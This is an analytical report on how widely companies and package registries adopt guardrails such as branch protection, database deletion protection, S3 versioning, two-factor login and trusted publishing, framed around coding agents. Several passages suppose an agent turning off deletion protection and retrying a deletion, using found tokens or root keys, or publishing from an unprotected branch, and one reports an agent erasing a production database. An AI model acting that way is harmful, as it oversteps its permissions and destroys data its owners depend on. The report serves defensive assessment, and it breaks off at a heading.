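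Legit Security's *2025 State of Application Risk* (2025) found a higher rate of protection. The default branch had no protection in 48% of repositories, so about 52% had some. Legit sells software that monitors how companies build their code. Its data come from its first assessments of enterprises over 18 months, roughly mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The companies ranged from fewer than 100 developers to thousands, and some had tens of thousands of repositories.

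Legit's repositories include public ones. Combining Wiz's public and private figures in the proportions above gives about 41% with protection, so the two vendors' figures are closer than 31% and 52%.

Legit reported that 48% of repositories did not require even one reviewer and 36% did not require two. These figures can't both describe the same set of repositories, because a repository that doesn't require one reviewer doesn't require two either. Legit may have checked the two policies on different sets, or the 36% may include only repositories that require exactly one reviewer, in which case 84% lack a two-reviewer rule. Legit doesn't explain the difference, so the 48% is the safer figure to use.

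Legit found branch-protection issues in 100% of the organizations it assessed, a much more alarming result than the same data gives when counted by repository. Legit doesn't publish its definition of an issue, but the term seems to cover much more than a missing rule. On average, 33% of an organization's repositories had exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys, and 30% had both exposed secrets and a branch-protection issue. About nine in ten repositories with exposed secrets therefore had an issue, far above the 48% of repositories with no protection.

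Legit also found that, on average, 17% of an organization's repositories had developers using generative AI tools without branch protection or code review. Compared with the 48% that had no protection, this suggests that developers were using AI tools in about a third of unprotected repositories. Most of those tools in 2023 and 2024 suggested code for a developer to accept and did not run commands, so the figure indicates where agents were likely to be used later rather than where they were already in use.

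A protected branch can also lose its protection between surveys. Legit describes a large enterprise where the security team kept enabling branch protection and the development team kept disabling it. A survey would record whichever team had acted last. Legit adds that large enterprises often give new developers admin access to every repository, so many of their agents may be exempt from branch protection under GitHub's default for administrators.

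### Two reports that are easy to misread

Orca Security, which also sells cloud-security tools, published more recent figures that look better. Its *State of AppSec Report* (2026) covers more than 1,000 customer organizations from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. It reports that 25% of organizations did not have branch protection enabled, 26% required no code review, and 11% allowed force pushes to the default branch. A reader might conclude from the first figure that three quarters of organizations protect their branches.

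Orca probably could not see every customer's repositories, because only 31% of the organizations in its report had the finding "signed commits not required". Signed commits carry cryptographic proof of who wrote them, and on GitHub they are optional unless an administrator adds a rule. If Orca could see all the repositories, 69% of organizations would be requiring signatures, which is hard to believe when Legit found that 56% of repositories allowed unsigned commits.

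A more likely explanation is that Orca divided by all its customers, including those that had never connected a code host to its product. Those customers can't have findings, so they look the same as customers with perfect settings. Orca doesn't publish the number of connected customers, but we can estimate it from the 31%. If almost every connected customer has at least one repository without the signature rule, then about 31% of customers were connected, and the 25% without branch protection would be about 80% of those connected. This estimate is rough, and an organization might count because of a single unprotected repository, but it fits the other vendors' data much better than the 25% does.

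Orca found that 13% of organizations let GitHub Actions workflows approve pull requests. Laliberte and Nachreiner reported that, in the Wiz data, 80% of repositories using GitHub Actions allowed this. A workflow's approval can satisfy a rule that requires one review, so an agent that can add or edit a workflow might get its own change approved without any person reading it.

The 11% figure for force pushes also understates exposure. An unprotected branch on GitHub accepts force pushes from anyone who can write to the repository, so most of the 25% without protection should be in the force-push count. Orca probably counted only branches that have rules but still permit force pushes.

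A newer study, Wiz's *State of SDLC Security 2026* (2026), covers more than 1,000 enterprise environments, with data from March and April 2026. It does not give the share of organizations that use branch protection or required review, but it reports that at least 71% have an AI coding assistant. Developers often adopted these tools without a company decision.

Comparing the two Wiz editions would be risky in any case. In the 2025 edition, 35% of GitHub repositories were public, while in the 2026 edition about 2% of all repositories were. GitHub supplied most of the 2025 data, so a real drop of that size would mean companies had made private or deleted the great majority of their public repositories within two years. A change in Wiz's customers or counting method is more plausible, and either could also shift a branch-protection rate by many points.

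### Which way the samples lean

A company that pays for security monitoring probably has more guardrails than one that doesn't. Laliberte and Nachreiner pointed out that Wiz's customers receive alerts about their problems and presumably fix some of them. Wiz says its sample may lean toward large, cloud-native enterprises, though it considers the results broadly representative. None of these vendors says much about small companies, and private repositories on GitHub's free plan can't have branch protection at all, so the 31% for private repositories is more likely to be too high than too low for private code in general.

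Legit's sample avoids part of this bias because Legit assessed companies when it first started working with them, before its product could have improved their settings. But companies that ask for such an assessment may already suspect a problem, which would lower the rate.

The vendors also profit from alarming results, which affects which numbers they publish more than whether the numbers are accurate. Several of Legit's headline findings apply to 100% of organizations, but a large company can be counted because of one bad repository out of thousands. Legit's 48% is more informative because it is a share of repositories. Datadog's perimeter figure errs in the other direction, since its loose definition makes customers look better protected than they are. It's also hard to see how any of these companies would gain from understating SCP use so much that the true rate is respectable when the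 reported rate is 2.3%.

A company can get better data on its own guardrails than any of these surveys provide. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) describes a view that combines rule results from all of an organization's repositories and lists the repositories where people bypass the rules most often. None of the vendors' branch-protection figures includes bypasses, so a company would still count as protected even if its administrators bypassed a required review every day.

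## Configuration studies: deletion protection and recoverable storage

Cloud providers have settings that either block a deletion or keep a copy that someone can restore. These settings can protect a database that an agent tries to delete by mistake, which branch rules can't do. There is less evidence about how often companies use them than about branch protection. One published figure covers versioning, and none of the studies cited here gives the share of production databases with deletion protection. Most of the evidence concerns AWS, so the details below do too.

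### When AWS refuses to delete a database

At launch, AWS turned deletion protection on by default only for databases created with the web console's "production" option. It is now on by default for every database created in the console, but not for those created through the API. If API users leave the setting off as often as Azure customers accept automatic keys, most databases that scripts and agents create are unprotected. Changing the setting causes no outage, so an agent could turn it off and retry a failed deletion without users getting any warning.

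If the deletion succeeds, recovery depends on which copies survive. AWS describes several:

- **Final snapshot.** The command-line tool makes the caller either name a last backup copy or explicitly skip it.
- **Automated backups.** The caller can keep these until their retention period ends. Even if the caller discards them, copies in other regions survive.
- **Manual snapshots.** AWS keeps these, though an agent clearing out a whole project might delete them with separate commands.
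- **Read replicas.** Live copies in the same region become independent databases.

AWS also says that its support team might be able to recover a database for up to six days after the deletion request.

A survey of deletion protection alone wouldn't measure how much data companies could lose, because that also depends on their backups. An agent could still empty the tables in a protected database, and a company without backups could lose everything. With good backups in another region, a company might lose a few hours of work even if it had no deletion protection.

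### Three settings for stored files

S3, the AWS file-storage service, offers versioning, Object Lock, and MFA delete to help prevent or undo deletions. Object Lock blocks deletion of a copy until a chosen date, and MFA delete requires a code from a physical or virtual device to permanently delete a copy. Both require versioning, which is off by default, so a bucket with default settings has none of the three.

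| Setting | Ordinary delete request | Request to delete a particular copy for good | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | File is gone | Not applicable | Everything |
| Versioning | File disappears from view; AWS keeps the copy | Succeeds | Anyone with permission can delete old copies or suspend versioning |
| Object Lock, governance mode | Same as versioning | Refused, unless the caller has a special permission and asks to bypass the lock | Administrators may have that permission |
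| Object Lock, compliance mode | Same as versioning | Refused for everyone | The lock expires |
| MFA delete | Same as versioning | Refused without the root user's device code | Very hard to set up |

According to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*, an ordinary deletion in a versioned bucket adds a "delete marker" but keeps the file, so the owner can restore it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder this way, the owner can undo the damage. An agent asked to reduce the storage bill is more dangerous, because it might permanently delete the old copies.

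Keeping old versions can be expensive because AWS charges for each one in full. A 10 GB file that a program rewrites every day takes up 300 GB after 30 days. Teams usually limit this with a lifecycle rule, under which S3 deletes old versions after a set number of days. A seven-day rule gives a team one week to notice a mistake. An agent could also cause a large deletion by writing a bad lifecycle rule, and AWS would delete the files later without another request.

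Object Lock closes most of these gaps, but turning it on for a bucket doesn't necessarily lock anything. Someone must also set a retention period, either on individual files or as a default for the bucket. A survey that counted buckets with Object Lock enabled could include buckets where every file is unlocked.

In governance mode, a caller with a special permission can bypass the lock by adding a line to the request. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* notes that the web console adds this line automatically. This makes the console riskier than the terminal, where an agent has to request the bypass explicitly, whereas for RDS the console is safer. In compliance mode, the only way to delete a locked file early is to delete the whole AWS account. If an agent mistakenly uploads several terabytes of data to such a bucket, the company has to pay to store it until the lock expires.

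Companies may also hesitate to enable Object Lock because they can't reverse the decision. Once it is on, AWS does not allow anyone to disable it or suspend the bucket's versioning.

### Why MFA delete is probably rare

Only the root user can turn on MFA delete. This is the identity AWS creates with each new account, and it has complete access to everything in it. AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* gives roughly these steps:

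1. Create access keys for the root user.
2. Register an authentication device for the root user.
3. Configure the command-line tool with the root keys, because the web console can't turn the setting on.
4. Change the bucket's versioning settings, supplying a code from the device.
5. Check that it works, then delete the root keys.

Between steps 3 and 5, the most powerful credentials in the account are on somebody's computer, where an agent could find them. AWS advises customers to use the root user only for tasks that need it.

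Many accounts no longer have a root login. In November 2024, AWS (2024) began letting companies remove root credentials from the accounts in their organization, and new accounts created in the organization have none by default. An administrator would have to restore the login before starting the steps above. Nearly all of Datadog's AWS customers use AWS Organizations, so this could affect most companies.

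MFA delete also can't be combined with lifecycle rules, and only the root user can permanently delete old versions once it is on, so old copies would build up until someone logged in as root to remove them. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon S3* lists one check that fails a versioned bucket without lifecycle rules and another that fails a bucket without MFA delete, so no bucket can pass both. The second check skips buckets with lifecycle rules, so a pass rate based on it would leave out many carefully managed buckets.

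MFA delete is a strong guardrail against an agent with a developer's credentials, because the agent can neither erase old copies nor suspend versioning. But a company could get much of the same protection from an SCP that bars everyone outside a small team from deleting old versions, and unlike MFA delete, the SCP would still allow lifecycle rules.

Security Hub's severity ratings may be another reason companies give all these settings low priority. It rates a publicly readable bucket as critical, a missing Object Lock as medium, and missing versioning or MFA delete as low. Those ratings make sense if the main worry is an outsider stealing data, but an agent that makes a mistake is more likely to delete data it already has access to.

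### The share of buckets with versioning

The only direct adoption rate here is for versioning, which Palo Alto Networks' *Ransomware in the Cloud* (2023) reports was enabled on 31% of S3 buckets. BetaNews' *Cloud storage vulnerable to ransomware attacks* attributes the same figure to Dig, a cloud-security company, so the two articles almost certainly describe the same study.

Object Lock and MFA delete both need versioning, so at most 31% of the buckets in that study could have had either one. The true rates are probably much lower, because both are much harder to use than versioning.

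Datadog's rule *S3 bucket is vulnerable to ransomware or deletion via internal access* flags a bucket when versioning, a default Object Lock period and MFA delete are all missing. Object Lock and MFA delete both require versioning, so the rule is essentially a check for versioning. It would flag about 69% of buckets like those in the 2023 study, but it would pass a versioned bucket whose old copies an agent could delete in seconds.

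Versioning is far less common than the public access block, which Datadog found on 79% of buckets. The difference is probably due partly to the block's safer default and partly to cost, because blocking public access is free while versioning adds storage charges.

The 31% figure counts all buckets equally. Many buckets hold logs or temporary files that nobody would need to restore, so the share of important data with versioning could be higher. On the other hand, a versioned bucket whose lifecycle rule deletes old copies after a day counts the same as one that keeps them for a year.

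### Ermetic's study of ransomware exposure

A much more alarming figure comes from Ermetic (2021), a cloud-security company that is now part of Tenable. It examined how easily criminals could hold S3 data to ransom, meaning that they take or lock the data and demand payment for its return. Tenable's *The Urgent Threat of Ransomware to S3 Buckets Due to Misconfigurations* explains the method. Ermetic scanned a sample of real company environments for identities, such as users, roles and virtual machines, that met three conditions:

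- The identity's permissions were enough to hold at least 90% of the buckets in one AWS account to ransom.
- Those buckets had no effective protection from versioning, Object Lock or MFA delete.
- A misconfiguration made the identity easier to take over, such as an old access key or a machine exposed to the internet.

Ermetic found at least one such identity in every environment. In over 95% of environments, at least one was a user with an access key that had not been rotated for 90 days. In almost 80%, at least one was a user with an active key that had been unused for more than 180 days.

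The study counted environments, and a single identity in a single account was enough for an environment to count. A company with ten AWS accounts would therefore count the same whether one account had such an identity or all ten did, so the result doesn't show that about 90% of buckets had no protection.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets with no protection | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
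| Where they are | All in one account | Every account |
| Most buckets one identity can reach in an account | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Age of that identity's access key | Three years | Two weeks |
| Counts as exposed in Ermetic's study | Yes | No |

Company A counts as exposed even though it has protected 91% of its buckets. Company B has protected none of its buckets but doesn't count as exposed, because its permissions are narrow and its keys are new.

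A bucket with versioning could still lack effective protection. One of the six attack methods Ermetic considered was to discard the customer's encryption key after taking the data, which makes the old versions unreadable too. An agent could cause the same loss by deleting an encryption key that looked unused.

Help Net Security's *AWS ransomware attacks* quotes Ermetic's chief executive saying that nearly all of an organization's buckets were vulnerable "in every single account we tested". The study reported a much weaker finding, that every environment had at least one such account.

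The summary of the study gives no sample size, but Ermetic reports one finding for "over 96%" of environments. If that means fewer than all of them, the study covered at least 26 environments, since one exception among 25 would give exactly 96%.

Some of the conditions in Ermetic's study don't matter for agents. An agent on a developer's laptop already has the credentials, so it doesn't matter whether an outsider could steal them. Ransomware also requires reading the data, while an accidental deletion doesn't. More identities could therefore cause an accidental loss than could carry out the ransomware attack the study describes. The study is five years old, but AWS still leaves versioning off by default.

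### Security settings in 812 Terraform projects

Many teams describe their cloud resources in files instead of setting them up by hand. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and makes the API calls that create the servers, databases and buckets. Some of these files are public, so researchers can study the settings without access to anyone's cloud account.

In *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) used Checkov, an open-source scanner, to check 812 open-source projects on GitHub. They started with 6,071 repositories collected between September 2022 and April 2023, then removed copies, inactive projects, tutorials and anything with fewer than two stars. They kept 287 Checkov rules that matched recognized security benchmarks, sorted them into eight categories and calculated how often the projects passed.

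| Category | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights by default | 98.9% | 32.3% | 98.8% |
| No passwords or keys in the code | 98.6% | 100% | No rules |
| No unnecessary exposure to internet addresses | 88.2% | 70.6% | 62.3% |
| Restricted access to resources | 82.6% | 78.7% | 72.4% |
| Encryption of data in transit | 63.1% | 63.3% | 3.5% |
| Encryption of stored data | 25.9% | 11.7% | 13.8% |
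| Logging and monitoring | 15.4% | 16.2% | 50.9% |
| Up-to-date versions and automatic updates | 10.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% |

None of the eight categories is about deletion or recovery. If any of the 287 rules checked for deletion protection or versioning, its result is part of a category with another name. MFA delete is also missing, although Security Hub's list shows that it was in the version of the Center for Internet Security's AWS benchmark that Verdet and colleagues used. They explain that Terraform can't carry out every recommendation in such benchmarks, and MFA delete may be one of those because it needs the root user's device code.

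Verdet and colleagues suggest that providers' defaults strongly affect adoption, and that people are more willing to add a setting that takes one line. Deletion protection takes one line in Terraform, but it also makes test databases harder to remove, so developers have a reason to leave it out.

They also reported that more popular projects follow more of the practices, with a correlation of 0.93 between stars and pass rate on AWS. They sorted the projects into ten groups by number of stars and compared the groups' averages, but the published value matches only the first nine groups. The tenth group, with the most popular projects, had the lowest pass rate of all, and including it reduces the correlation to about 0.41.

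### Code and running systems

A scan of infrastructure code can overstate or understate the protections in place. Google encrypts most data automatically, so its customers seldom need to specify encryption in their code. The 3.5% and 13.8% in the table therefore don't mean that most of the data was unencrypted.

Something similar may have happened with the safer method that AWS virtual machines can use to fetch credentials. Verdet and colleagues found that the code had turned off the older method in only 48 of 963 cases (5%), while Datadog found the safer method enforced on 32% of running machines in 2024. The studies cover different years and users, but defaults outside the code may explain some of the gap.

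A Terraform file that doesn't mention deletion protection produces an unprotected database, because Terraform works through the API, where protection is off by default. A Datadog rule for CloudFormation, AWS's own equivalent of Terraform, requires the file to turn deletion protection on explicitly.

Even an accurate scan of configuration files shows only the settings a database is created with. Someone might turn the protection on by hand later, or turn it off for maintenance and forget to turn it back on. One file may create hundreds of databases, and another may never be run. An agent that can edit the files can remove the line and apply the change. Terraform can also delete everything it created with one command, which is how an agent erased the production database of the course site DataTalks.Club.

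Checking the running databases avoids these problems but can miss deletion protection in Aurora, where it is set on the cluster rather than on each instance. AWS warns that some databases in Aurora clusters will fail its monitoring rule, *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*, which checks instances. Prowler checks the cluster instead.

Suppose a company has ten separate databases and five Aurora clusters with three instances each, all with deletion protection on. Prowler would report all 25 instances as protected. If all 15 Aurora instances failed the AWS rule, that rule would report 10 of 25, or 40%, as protected.

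## Registry records: two-factor login and publishing controls

A package registry records every account and upload, so it can measure adoption across its whole population, without the sampling problems of vendor telemetry or scans of public code. Registries publish few of these numbers, however, and some count maintainers while others count projects or files, which can give very different impressions of the same registry. A faulty release is also harder to undo than a deleted database, because a company can restore its own data from a backup but can't recall a release that other people have already installed.

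### Optional and required 2FA

Few npm maintainers used 2FA while it was optional. In *npm Security 2019 in Review*, Baldwin, the company's head of security, reported that 9.27% of maintainers were covered by 2FA and said that all of them should be. The figure gives every maintainer equal weight, whether they have one abandoned test package or code that runs in millions of projects.

npm's mandatory cohorts began with the top 100 packages in February 2022, and the top 500 followed in May. The last group, described in GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, covers packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

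No source cited here gives a newer npm figure than 9.27%, but GitHub ran a similar program for its own users. In April 2024 it reported that 95% of the users it had targeted through 2023 had enrolled. The two figures come from different services, and the 95% covers only people GitHub had told to enroll, but the requirement is still by far the most likely reason for such a large gap.

In 2022, PyPI gave 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of its top projects to prepare for its 2024 requirement that every account use two-factor login. Accounts still differ in the strength of their second factor. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant form, such as a security key.

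Many of the others presumably rely on six-digit codes from an app, which are also weaker than security keys against an agent. The app calculates each code from a stored secret and the current time, so an agent that finds a copy of the secret on the laptop can calculate the code itself. A typical security key responds only after someone touches it.

### Which registries require 2FA

As of August 2026, PyPI and NuGet were the only large registries that required 2FA of everyone.

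| Registry | Used for | Packages | Who must use 2FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 5,745,146 | Maintainers of high-impact packages, and anyone who publishes without a bypass token |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1,002,426 | Nobody |
| PyPI | Python | 928,948 | Everyone |
| NuGet | .NET | 840,288 | Everyone |
| Maven Central | Java | 615,793 | Nobody |
| Packagist | PHP | 510,123 | Nobody |
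| crates.io | Rust | 325,536 | Nobody |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 211,106 | Owners of packages with more than 180 million downloads |

PyPI and NuGet hold about 17% of the packages in the table, and the four registries with no requirement hold about 24%. Most of the rest are on npm.

Of the four registries that don't require 2FA, Docker Hub and Packagist offer it as an option. In May 2026, Packagist's team announced plans to make it mandatory, beginning with organizations and maintainers of larger packages. crates.io accepts only GitHub logins and doesn't check whether the GitHub account has 2FA, although people have proposed that it should.

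Maven Central's publishing portal has no two-factor login of its own, so an account has it only if the owner signs in through a GitHub or Google account that uses it. The registry requires a cryptographic signature on every file. This would stop an agent that has only the account's password, but many maintainers probably keep the signing key on the same laptop as the password.

Several smaller registries also don't require a second factor, including pub.dev (Dart), Hex.pm (Erlang and Elixir), Clojars (Clojure), and the Terraform Registry. Hackage (Haskell) and CPAN (Perl) don't offer one. CPAN emails a notice after each upload, which might alert a maintainer to an agent's mistake but wouldn't prevent it.

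Other registries have no publisher accounts to protect. Go's module proxy, with about 2.3 million packages, copies code from hosts such as GitHub, so an agent can release a new version of a Go package by pushing a version tag. Homebrew and conda-forge accept new versions as pull requests. In these cases the code host's rules control publishing, and an organization that has protected only its main branch may have left its version tags open.

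### Tokens that skip the second factor

PyPI's 2FA requirement protects the login to its website. A maintainer who uploads from the command line normally uses an API token instead, and uploading with a token doesn't require a second factor. An agent that finds the token in a settings file can therefore publish, even though 100% of PyPI accounts have 2FA.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. In six of them, the attacker had only a publishing token. One target was ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. In 2024, after PyPI began requiring two-factor login, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it with a token that the project had failed to revoke.

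npm asks for the second factor at the moment of publishing, which is stricter, except when it receives a bypass token. npm's *Requiring 2FA for package publishing and settings modification* lists three settings for each package:

- **No 2FA requirement.**
- **2FA or a token.** A person publishing interactively needs the second factor, but an automated upload with a token doesn't.
- **2FA with tokens disallowed.** Someone has to supply the second factor for each release, unless it comes through trusted publishing.

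According to npm's newer documentation, a bypass token skips every 2FA requirement on the account and the package, except under the third setting. A survey of packages that "require 2FA" could therefore include many that would accept an upload from an agent with such a token. None of the studies cited here reports how many packages disallow tokens, which would be the best measure of this guardrail.

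An ordinary npm login is safer to leave on a laptop than a bypass token, which can publish without a second factor. In December 2025, GitHub revoked npm's older "classic" tokens, and developers now run `npm login` to start a session that lasts two hours. An agent can use that session for other tasks, but it needs the second factor to publish. A maintainer's exposure therefore depends mostly on whether a bypass token is also on the machine.

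### npm's 2026 limits on bypass tokens

GitHub is taking abilities away from bypass tokens in stages.

| Date | Change | What an agent with a bypass token can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2026 | npm cancels all bypass tokens that can publish | Nothing with a canceled token, but everything as before with a new one |
| 31 July 2026 | Bypass tokens can no longer manage accounts, organizations or package settings | Publish directly to any package the token covers |
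| Around January 2027 | Bypass tokens lose direct publishing | Read private packages and submit releases for a maintainer's approval |

The May reset followed a wave of attacks using malware that steals developers' credentials, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026). The reset broke some automated releases until maintainers set up new credentials. It usefully removed forgotten tokens but didn't stop anyone from creating new ones.

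According to GitHub, the July change also covers a package's trusted publishing settings. Before the change, a program with a bypass token could have registered its own build workflow and kept publishing after the owner revoked the token.

As of December 2026, a bypass token can still publish directly, so the most serious gap for agents will stay open for at least a few more weeks. After January, the token will still be able to read private packages. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) directs automated releases to either trusted publishing or staged publishing, and a maintainer who chooses trusted publishing with direct release will still have no human approval step.

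The same announcement introduced version 12 of the npm command-line tool, which no longer runs the install scripts of downloaded packages unless the developer allows them. An agent installing a package is therefore less likely to trigger code that searches the laptop for tokens. However, this default is in software on the developer's machine, and an agent that can run npm commands can also approve the scripts.

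### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with the same kind of identity exchange that keyless authentication uses in the cloud. On npm, a release from GitHub Actions goes through these steps:

1. A maintainer opens the package's settings and registers the GitHub owner, the repository and the filename of the release workflow. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, a setting that can require approval before a job runs.
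2. The workflow starts on one of GitHub's machines and requests an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which states the repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. The npm tool sends the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the package's registered workflows.
5. If one of them matches, the registry grants a short-lived credential for publishing, and the workflow uploads the release.

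npm still accepts manual releases and token uploads after a maintainer registers a workflow. Optimism (2026), which develops blockchain software, warns that tokens on maintainers' laptops remain valid after a move to trusted publishing.

In March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. Earlier releases had come through a trusted publisher, according to Santos-Grueiro, who describes the attack. Optimism attributes it to a publishing token on the maintainer's laptop. A survey of trusted publishing taken the day before the attack would have counted axios as an adopter.

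Moving releases into a build pipeline also makes the pipeline a more valuable target. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, advised maintainers of security-sensitive packages to put off trusted publishing until the controls for it matured. For small or critical projects, it recommended publishing by hand with 2FA and logging out afterwards. That suits a maintainer who uses an agent, as long as the agent can't supply the second factor and the machine holds no token that bypasses 2FA.

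### Uptake at PyPI

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects were using it. It accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year, or roughly 780,000 out of over 3.9 million.

Trusted publishing covered about one in 18 PyPI projects and one in five uploads. The count of 50,000 projects using it dates from December 2025, and is 5.4% of the roughly 929,000 packages PyPI had in August 2026. PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025. At that pace, it would have had about 842,000 in December, which makes the rate 5.9%.

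Active projects account for much of the difference, since a project that hasn't released anything for years has little reason to register a workflow. Counting files may also overstate the share of releases. A package with compiled code often needs a separate file for each operating system and Python version, so one release can add dozens of files.

The project rate is more informative than the upload rate about what an agent on a laptop can publish. An abandoned project adds nothing to the year's uploads, but an agent can publish a new version of it if its owner's old token still works.

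The monthly figures show fast growth. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) compares February 2024 with October 2025:

| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded | 241,000 | 377,000 |
| Share through trusted publishing | About 10% | Over 25% |
| Files through trusted publishing | About 24,000 | At least 94,000 |
| Files uploaded in other ways | About 217,000 | At most 283,000 |

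The last two rows follow from the first two. Trusted publishing roughly quadrupled, and uploads by other methods probably also grew, by up to 30%. Trusted publishing's share of uploads is growing, but it hasn't yet reduced the number of files that people upload with stored credentials.

PyPI doesn't say how many of the 50,000 projects have deleted their old tokens. An attacker used a leftover token from ultralytics even though the project had an automated release workflow, so the number of projects that block uploads from a laptop could be far below 50,000.

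### Two npm audits and some better data

Two small audits of popular npm packages seem to disagree. *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* (2026), by the package-scoring service Commit, reports that 13 of the 27 most-downloaded packages use trusted publishing. Another audit, from 13 April 2026, found provenance on only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages.

Both audits looked for provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built a release, not trusted publishing. npm introduced provenance in 2023, and trusted publishing became generally available in July 2025, according to GitHub (2025). A workflow can add provenance while still publishing with a stored token. A release through trusted publishing has no provenance if the code is in a private repository or the build runs on CircleCI, one of the supported build services. Commit tells maintainers that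 they can enable trusted publishing by adding one option to the publish command, but that option only adds provenance and leaves the stored token in use.

The two audits agree on ten of the eleven packages they both cover, a closer match than their headlines suggest. The exception is uuid, for which Commit found provenance and the April audit did not. Timing probably explains the difference, because Santos-Grueiro's records show that a version of uuid was published through a trusted publisher on 19 April, six days after the April audit.

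The choice of packages accounts for most of the gap. Commit's list includes React and Express, which each have under 100 million weekly downloads, while the 50th package in the April audit had 152 million, so Commit didn't check the 27 most downloaded packages. Its list has more frameworks and build tools, which often have automated releases. The April list is mostly small utilities that other packages depend on. A single developer maintains 13 of them, and none of those 13 has provenance.

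Commit's total of 13 also doesn't match its own table, which lists 25 packages and marks nine as positive. Even if the two missing packages were both positive, the total would be 11.

Santos-Grueiro's samples are a better guide. He drew popular packages from npm's 300 most-downloaded and random ones from a general index, and kept only those with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. By contrast, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages across npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*.

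| Packages | Share with provenance or a similar record |
|---|---|
| 50 most-downloaded on npm | 12% |
| Popular on npm, with regular releases | 51.4% |
| Random on npm, with regular releases | 25.9% |
| All packages on each of four registries, latest release only | 2.0% to 6.6% |

The requirement for regular releases removed about half of the popular candidates and 86% of the random ones. It also helps explain why the figure in the second row is so much higher than the one in the first. For example, the utility package ms has 395 million weekly downloads, but its current version dates from 2020, before provenance existed. Santos-Grueiro aimed for only about 120 packages in each group, so the gap between popular and random packages could be anywhere from 13 to 37 percentage points.

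The range Solarin and colleagues published might be slightly too high. They found 5,206 crates.io packages and 1,799 RubyGems packages with such records, which are 1.6% and 0.9% of the registries' August 2026 totals. Both percentages are below the bottom of the range. Solarin and colleagues may have left some packages out of their denominator.

A registry may also accept a release without provenance from a package whose earlier releases had it. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published stable releases with provenance, 19 later published one without it. One was uuid, where a maintainer published a security fix by hand ten days after the package's April release. The registry accepted the fix because manual publishing was still allowed.

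pnpm, an alternative to the npm command-line tool, can detect such a change. It has an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. If an agent published a release from a laptop by mistake, and the project's releases normally had provenance, pnpm users with the setting on would not receive it. But the setting also blocks legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023.

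Delaying installation may be more practical. pnpm now waits a day by default before it installs a new release, if an older version will work. The malicious releases in the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. It would also protect users from an agent's accidental release if the maintainer noticed it within the day.

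### Why valid provenance didn't stop two attacks

TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications, had adopted the recommended controls before it was attacked on 11 May 2026. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer had 2FA and that the project had moved to trusted publishing, so there was no long-lived npm token to steal. The attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* (2026).

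The attackers published the releases by getting into the build pipeline. The advisory in GitLab's database lists three weaknesses they combined. A workflow gave too much trust to code from outside contributors, the project's builds shared a cache that those contributors could tamper with, and code running on the build machine could read the workflow's identity token from memory. The registry received a genuine token from a registered workflow and accepted the releases.

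The malicious versions also had valid provenance, because the project's own workflow had published them. Provenance shows where a release came from, but not whether anyone reviewed the code or whether the build machine was clean. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026), and has since removed the unsafe workflow patterns, cleared its caches and tightened its publishing controls.

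The Red Hat attack began on a developer's computer, which makes it closer to a coding agent's situation. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces it to a malicious VS Code extension. Attackers used the extension to take over a GitHub account, then pushed unauthorized commits to the company's repositories. They compromised 32 npm packages, which Red Hat uses to build the web interface of its Hybrid Cloud Console. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and found that none had reached its products.

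BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attackers avoided the main branch's protection by pushing a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches and publishing from there. The registry accepted the releases, and the packages had valid provenance. npm's registration form has fields for the repository, the workflow filename and an optional environment, but none for the branch. If no environment is set, a workflow with the right filename on any branch can match.

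An agent with a developer's GitHub credentials may have the same access as the developer. Suppose someone asks it to repair a failing release workflow, and it edits the file on a new branch and runs it to test the fix. If the run reaches the publish step, the unfinished code becomes a public release. A scan for branch protection would still rate the repository as protected, and a count of packages using trusted publishing would still include this one. A GitHub environment that requires approval, which npm's documentation recommends, would hold the job until a person approved it.

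Santos-Grueiro examined npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. These were under 3% of the 4,229 malicious versions he counted, so other routes, including stolen credentials, were far more common.

### Staged publishing

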